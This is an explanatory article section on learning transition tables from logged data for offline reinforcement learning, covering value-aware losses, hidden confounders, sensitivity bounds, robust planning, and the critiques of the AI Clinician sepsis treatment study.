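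Farahmand and colleagues proposed *value-aware model learning* in 2017 for this reason. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes its loss as the largest error in expected next-state value across a chosen class of value functions, measured on the logged pairs. A later version uses the planner's current values instead of the whole class. *Equivalence Between Wasserstein and Value-Aware Loss for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the extreme example in which all states have the same value. Any transition table then gives correct values, but a learner that ignores this fact may need many samples to guarantee a good policy.

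The value-aware loss brings no benefit in a full table with separate rows. The observed frequencies already reproduce the average of every value function over a row's records, so they also minimise this loss on the log. This fits the observation in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that value-aware methods help most when the model cannot fully represent the environment.

The experimental evidence is mixed. Lambert and colleagues named the problem *objective mismatch* in 2020, after finding that better one-step predictions did not always come with better control. But *Model-Advantage and Value-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that early tests of value-aware losses used small problems, and one practical version gave negative results on simulated control tasks such as balancing a pendulum.

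### Hidden causes and merged states

Suppose half of a clinic's patients are severe cases. The doctors treat 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones, but the log does not record severity.

| | Recovery, severe | Recovery, mild | True average | Share in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Not treated | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

Treatment helps both groups. But 90% of the treated patients are severe, so their recovery rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.54. Only 10% of the untreated patients are severe, so their recovery rate is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.75. A planner using these counts withholds treatment from everybody and predicts that 75% will recover. Only 55% will, compared with 64.5% under the doctors' routine and 70% if everybody receives treatment.

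Severity is a *confounder* here, a variable that affects both the choice of action and the outcome. The row for treated patients mixes the rows for severe and mild cases, in proportions that depend on whom the doctors treat. The row therefore reflects both the environment and the logging policy, and it becomes wrong when the policy changes.

The earlier safeguards do not help, because they protect against having too few records. With 1,000 patients, each action has 500 records, and the difference between the two rates is about seven standard errors. With 100,000 patients, it is about 71. Laplace's rule changes the estimates by at most 0.001. Under a uniform prior, the posterior probability that treatment is better is less than one in a billion. A pessimistic planner subtracts almost the same small penalty from both actions and withholds treatment. SPIBB copies the logging policy only where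 records are scarce. Here they are plentiful, so it also withholds treatment and performs worse than the logging policy, which it is meant to prevent.

Checking the table against the log does not reveal the problem either. Half the patients received treatment, so the table predicts a recovery rate of 0.5 × 0.54 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.645 under the doctors' routine, which is exactly right. The error appears only when somebody uses the table to evaluate a different policy.

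If the log records severity, separate rows for severe and mild cases solve the problem. Analysts can also create the problem themselves by merging the two groups into one state so that they need less data. They can discover this mistake by splitting the state and counting again, which is impossible when the log omits the variable. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, stress that no statistical test can confirm that the data contain every confounder. That judgement has to come from people who know how doctors made the decisions.

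*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment by Oberst and Sontag that shows the effect over many steps. They used a sepsis simulator, hid the patients' glucose levels and diabetes status, and estimated a transition table by counting. Two standard methods of evaluating a policy from logged data gave optimistic results for the policy learned from this table, but it performed poorly when they ran it in the full simulator.

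### Bounds on the effect of a hidden cause

An analyst who suspects a hidden cause can still calculate how much it could matter. Without further assumptions, the log gives the recovery rate with treatment only for the half who were treated, and that rate is 0.54. If everyone had been treated, anywhere from none to all of the other half might have recovered, so the overall rate would lie between 0.27 and 0.77. Without treatment, the range is 0.38 to 0.88. Both ranges are 0.5 wide, and collecting more data of the same kind would not narrow them.

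*Sensitivity analysis* narrows these ranges by assuming a limit on the strength of the hidden cause. One common model assumes that the hidden cause multiplies or divides the odds of treatment by at most a factor Λ. In this example, the overall odds are even, so each treated patient represents between 1 + 1/Λ and 1 + Λ patients in the whole population, with an average of 2. The upper bound comes from giving the largest weights to patients who recovered, and the lower bound from giving them to patients who did not.

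| Largest change in the odds, Λ | Recovery if everybody is treated | Recovery if nobody is treated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden cause) | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.41 to 0.66 | 0.63 to 0.81 |
| 9 | 0.30 to 0.74 | 0.42 to 0.86 |
| No limit | 0.27 to 0.77 | 0.38 to 0.88 |

The two ranges start to overlap when Λ reaches about 1.84, so a fairly weak hidden cause is enough to cast doubt on the apparent advantage of withholding treatment. The true factor in the example is 9, since the odds of treatment are 9 to 1 for severe cases and 1 to 9 for mild ones. An analyst cannot calculate this factor from the log. They might gauge it by how much known variables, such as age, affect the doctors' choices, but the hidden variable could have a stronger effect.

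The bounds widen quickly over repeated decisions. If a hidden cause can change the odds by a factor of 2 at each of 13 steps, the weight of a whole treatment history can be wrong by a factor of up to 2¹³, or about 8,000. Useful bounds for long treatments therefore need stronger assumptions, for instance that the hidden cause affects only a few decisions.

The hidden variable can also be the action. *Learning from the Unseen* (Bian, Zhou and Cui, 2026) studies logs where the recorded action may differ from the real one, as when a nurse enters a dose late or a patient never receives a drug that a doctor ordered. Suppose true recovery rates are 0.70 with treatment and 0.55 without, there is no confounding, half the patients receive treatment, and one record in five, at random, has the wrong action. The recovery rates estimated from the counts then approach 0.67 and 0.58, so the apparent benefit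 falls from 0.15 to 0.09.

Bian and colleagues use the next state to help infer which action really occurred. For example, if a drug changes the distribution of blood pressure, the pressure afterwards helps to identify whether the patient received it. They prove that a policy's value can be recovered from the log if the recorded action is better than a guess and the real action affects both the reward and the next state. The recorded action, the reward and the next state must also be independent of each other given the current state and real action. Unrecorded severity would usually violate this last condition because it affects both the reward and the next state, so the method does not generally correct for confounding.

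### Dynamics that change after logging

A transition table that describes past data perfectly can still mispredict future outcomes. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, warn that a learned policy may fail at another hospital, or at the same hospital a year later if standards of treatment change. A change in background care that the table does not model, such as a new antibiotic, can alter the outcome of every recorded action.

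*Distributionally robust planning* prepares for such changes by choosing the policy that performs best under the worst transition table within a fixed distance of the estimated one. Shi and Chi (2022) study a tabular version that uses the same Bellman equation as other robust planners. For each state-action pair, the plausible rows are all rows p with D(p‖P̂) ≤ σ, where D is the relative entropy, P̂ is the pair's estimated row and σ is the largest change the user wants to guard against. Unlike a confidence set, this set does not shrink as records accumulate, because more records from before a change do not make the change smaller.

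In the running example with σ = 0.1, the lowest success probability for action 1 is 0.378, so its value falls from 5.4 to 3.40. For action 2, the estimated row gives the bad end zero probability. Any row that gives it a positive probability is infinitely far away in relative entropy, so the set contains only the estimated row and the value stays at 9. Robustness to change therefore does not protect against a lucky record. Shi and Chi also subtract a penalty for rows with few records, and they need the log to cover the pairs that their optimal robust policy would visit under any table in the set.

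The user has to choose σ, and the choice can determine the policy. Suppose the clinic also has a well-recorded treatment that always leads to a state worth 5, so its value is 4.5 and relative entropy allows no change in its row. The planner chooses action 1 when σ is below about 0.02 and the other treatment when σ is larger. At σ = 0.92 or more, the worst case for action 1 is certain failure. A log that spans several years or hospitals can show how much the rows have varied, for example through Anderson and Goodman's tests of constancy. Using that variation to set σ assumes that future changes will be no larger.

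### A sepsis table with 18,750 rows

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known attempt to plan medical treatment from a table of counts. It used past records to recommend doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that constrict the blood vessels. Doctors use both to treat low blood pressure in sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but they disagree about when to give each and how much.

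The researchers took 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston hospital, and used 80% of them to build the table. They took up to 72 hours of each patient's stay, divided it into four-hour steps, and described each step with 48 variables, such as heart rate and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm grouped similar steps into 750 states, and the researchers added two end states, death and discharge. Each of the two drugs had five dose levels, one for no drug and four for the quartiles of the doses given, so there were 25 actions. The reward was +100 for survival to 90 days and −100 for death, and the discount factor γ was 0.99.

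The table therefore had 750 × 25 = 18,750 rows. The 13,666 admissions in the training data had about 14.4 steps each, or roughly 197,000 records in total, an average of 10.5 per row. With 750 possible next states, a row would need at least 188 records before the usual bound on its L1 error becomes informative. Real rows need fewer records than this worst case because patients usually move between a limited number of states. But doctors favour some doses over others, so many rows had fewer records than average.

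To deal with thin rows, the researchers restricted the planner to actions that doctors took fairly often and excluded transitions with fewer than five records. This removes cases like actions 2 and 3 in the running example. But an estimate from five records can still be far off by chance. An action with a true success rate of 0.3 has about a 3% chance of succeeding in at least four of five trials.

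Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), replying to critics in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, report that doctors chose the planner's recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. They present this as evidence of caution. In the other 237 states, nearly a third, doctors chose the recommended action at most 5% of the time. An average state has about 263 records, so such an action would appear in at most about 13 of them.

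### How the researchers evaluated the policy

Estimating a policy's value from the table would repeat the table's errors, so the researchers used *weighted importance sampling* on held-out patients, which weights each patient's outcome according to how likely the new policy was to make the doctors' decisions. They built 500 models from different samples and clusterings and chose the one with the highest lower confidence bound on these patients. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 intensive care units in a separate database. The median estimate was 84.5 for the learned policy and 56.9 for the doctors.

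A rough conversion to mortality makes the first figure, 84.5, hard to believe. Hospital mortality in the second database was 16.4%, which would give the doctors a value of 67.2 without discounting. Their estimated value was 56.9, so discounting seems to have reduced the final reward to about 85% of its size. If stays were equally long under the new policy, a value of 84.5 would mean that only about one patient in a thousand died. Even without discounting, 84.5 would imply a mortality of about 8%, half the actual rate.

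Gottesman and colleagues had found a likely source of such errors some months earlier, on a similar sepsis table from the same database. Komorowski, Celi and Faisal worked on both this study and the 2018 one. Of 3,855 test patients, only 25 on average had received exactly the treatments that the learned policy recommended throughout their stay. Those patients stayed for 3.7 steps on average, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always followed the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

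The 2018 study softened its policy so that it took the recommended action 99% of the time and split the remaining 1% among the other actions. This gives every patient some weight. But if that 1% is split evenly among 24 actions, a single disagreement between doctor and policy makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than agreement would, other things being equal. The estimate still depends mainly on patients whose doctors agreed with the policy.

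### Criticism of the sepsis policy

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out the odd result that, in most of the original paper's 500 models, a policy of never giving either drug had a higher estimated value than the doctors' treatment. Gottesman and colleagues found the same with one of their estimators. They explained that the only patients whose records match a policy of no treatment are those whose doctors saw no need to treat them, and these patients were less ill to begin with. This is the same confounding as in the earlier example, but here it affects the evaluation.

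Komorowski and colleagues accepted this explanation for the no-drug policy but denied that it applied to their own policy, which recommended vasopressors more often than doctors gave them. This answers the charge that their policy scored well simply by doing nothing, but it does not show that the patients whose treatment matched the policy were as ill as the rest. In Gottesman and colleagues' data, the matching patients had short stays, which suggests that such groups can be unusual.

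As further evidence, the original paper reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. Gottesman and colleagues reproduced this pattern with their own policy, then drew the same graphs for a random policy and for no treatment. In all three cases, mortality was lowest where the actual and recommended doses nearly matched. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, and most of the dose levels are small compared with the largest doses. Almost any policy's recommendations therefore appear close to the doses that doctors gave the patients who were likely to survive.

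Jeter and colleagues also asked for evidence that the transition table fitted the data. In reply, Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million patient histories under the doctors' policy. Mortality was 22.47% in the simulation and 22.5% in the data, and the average length was 14.51 steps in the simulation and 14.42 in the data. This very close match is only weak evidence that the table fits. If a chain's transition and starting-state probabilities are the observed frequencies in a set of complete histories, it reproduces their mortality and average length exactly, whether or not the Markov assumption holds. The confounded table for severe and mild patients would therefore pass the same test.

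The choice of states seems to be a more serious weakness. Gottesman and colleagues grouped their data into 100 states, then repeated the clustering from different random starting points. The resulting policies agreed with the first one on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 states, agreement fell to 14%. Choosing among the 25 actions at random would give 4% agreement. The patients and the planning method were the same each time, so much of what the policies recommended came from how the algorithm happened to group patients.

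Time steps can merge information too. Jeter and colleagues describe a patient whose blood pressure collapses and recovers after a vasopressor, all within one four-hour step. The record may then show a normal average pressure and a vasopressor dose, and the table cannot show which came first. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that four hours was coarse and called it a compromise given the amount of data available.

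Some learned policies were unsafe. Gottesman and colleagues' planner tended to recommend minimal treatment for the most severely ill patients. Nearly all of these patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the rarely tried alternative looked better. Similarly, Jeter and colleagues' version recommended no drugs for a patient during hours of low blood pressure. This is weaker evidence against Komorowski and colleagues' original system, because Jeter and colleagues built their own model from 5,366 patients with one-hour steps and showed only one patient. Komorowski and colleagues replied that their system was a proof of concept and was not ready for clinical use.

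### Sepsis tables since 2019

Researchers still use the table, partly for purposes that do not depend on its medical accuracy. Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024), in *ICU-Sepsis*, rebuilt it as a public test problem for learning algorithms, with 716 states and the same 25 actions. They raised the minimum number of records for a permitted action from 5 to 20. Any action below the threshold gets the average of the permitted actions' rows in that state, so choosing it has the same effect as picking a permitted action at random.

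This convention does not change the best value in the simulation, because an average over the permitted actions cannot exceed the value of the best one. But the entries for excluded treatments contain no information about what those treatments do. In the running example, actions 2 and 3 would both get action 1's row and a value of 5.4, although action 3's true value is 0.45. Anyone who used such a table outside the simulation would have to remove the excluded actions from the policy.

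In the rebuilt table, patients survive 78% of the time under both the doctors' estimated policy and random actions, and 88% of the time under the optimal policy. The first two rates could match even if doctors' choices matter. The threshold has already removed the unusual treatments, and if doctors give stronger treatment to sicker patients for reasons the states do not capture, its benefit would not show in the counts. The 88% is exact for the simulated process, but as a forecast for real patients it would be subject to the optimizer's curse. Choudhary and colleagues state that nobody should use the table to guide medical practice.

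Evaluation has remained the main difficulty. In *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, Yu and Huang (2023) still described it as a severe challenge and proposed rewards that combine causes of death with indicators from treatment guidelines. The sepsis records may also be inaccurate. Bian and colleagues applied their method to MIMIC-III because its treatment entries may not match what patients received.

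Other researchers have studied what doctors do with such advice. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) based its prototype on the 2018 system and cited an estimate that sepsis models could reduce mortality from about 13% to 5%. It also acknowledges that a treatment's effect on an individual patient is largely unknowable, which makes that estimate hard to check. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) scores critical care physicians' choices against expert ratings of the possible dose combinations. This avoids estimating what would have happened to each patient under another treatment, but it measures agreement with expert opinion, and the sepsis table was originally meant to find treatments better than those experts were already choosing.
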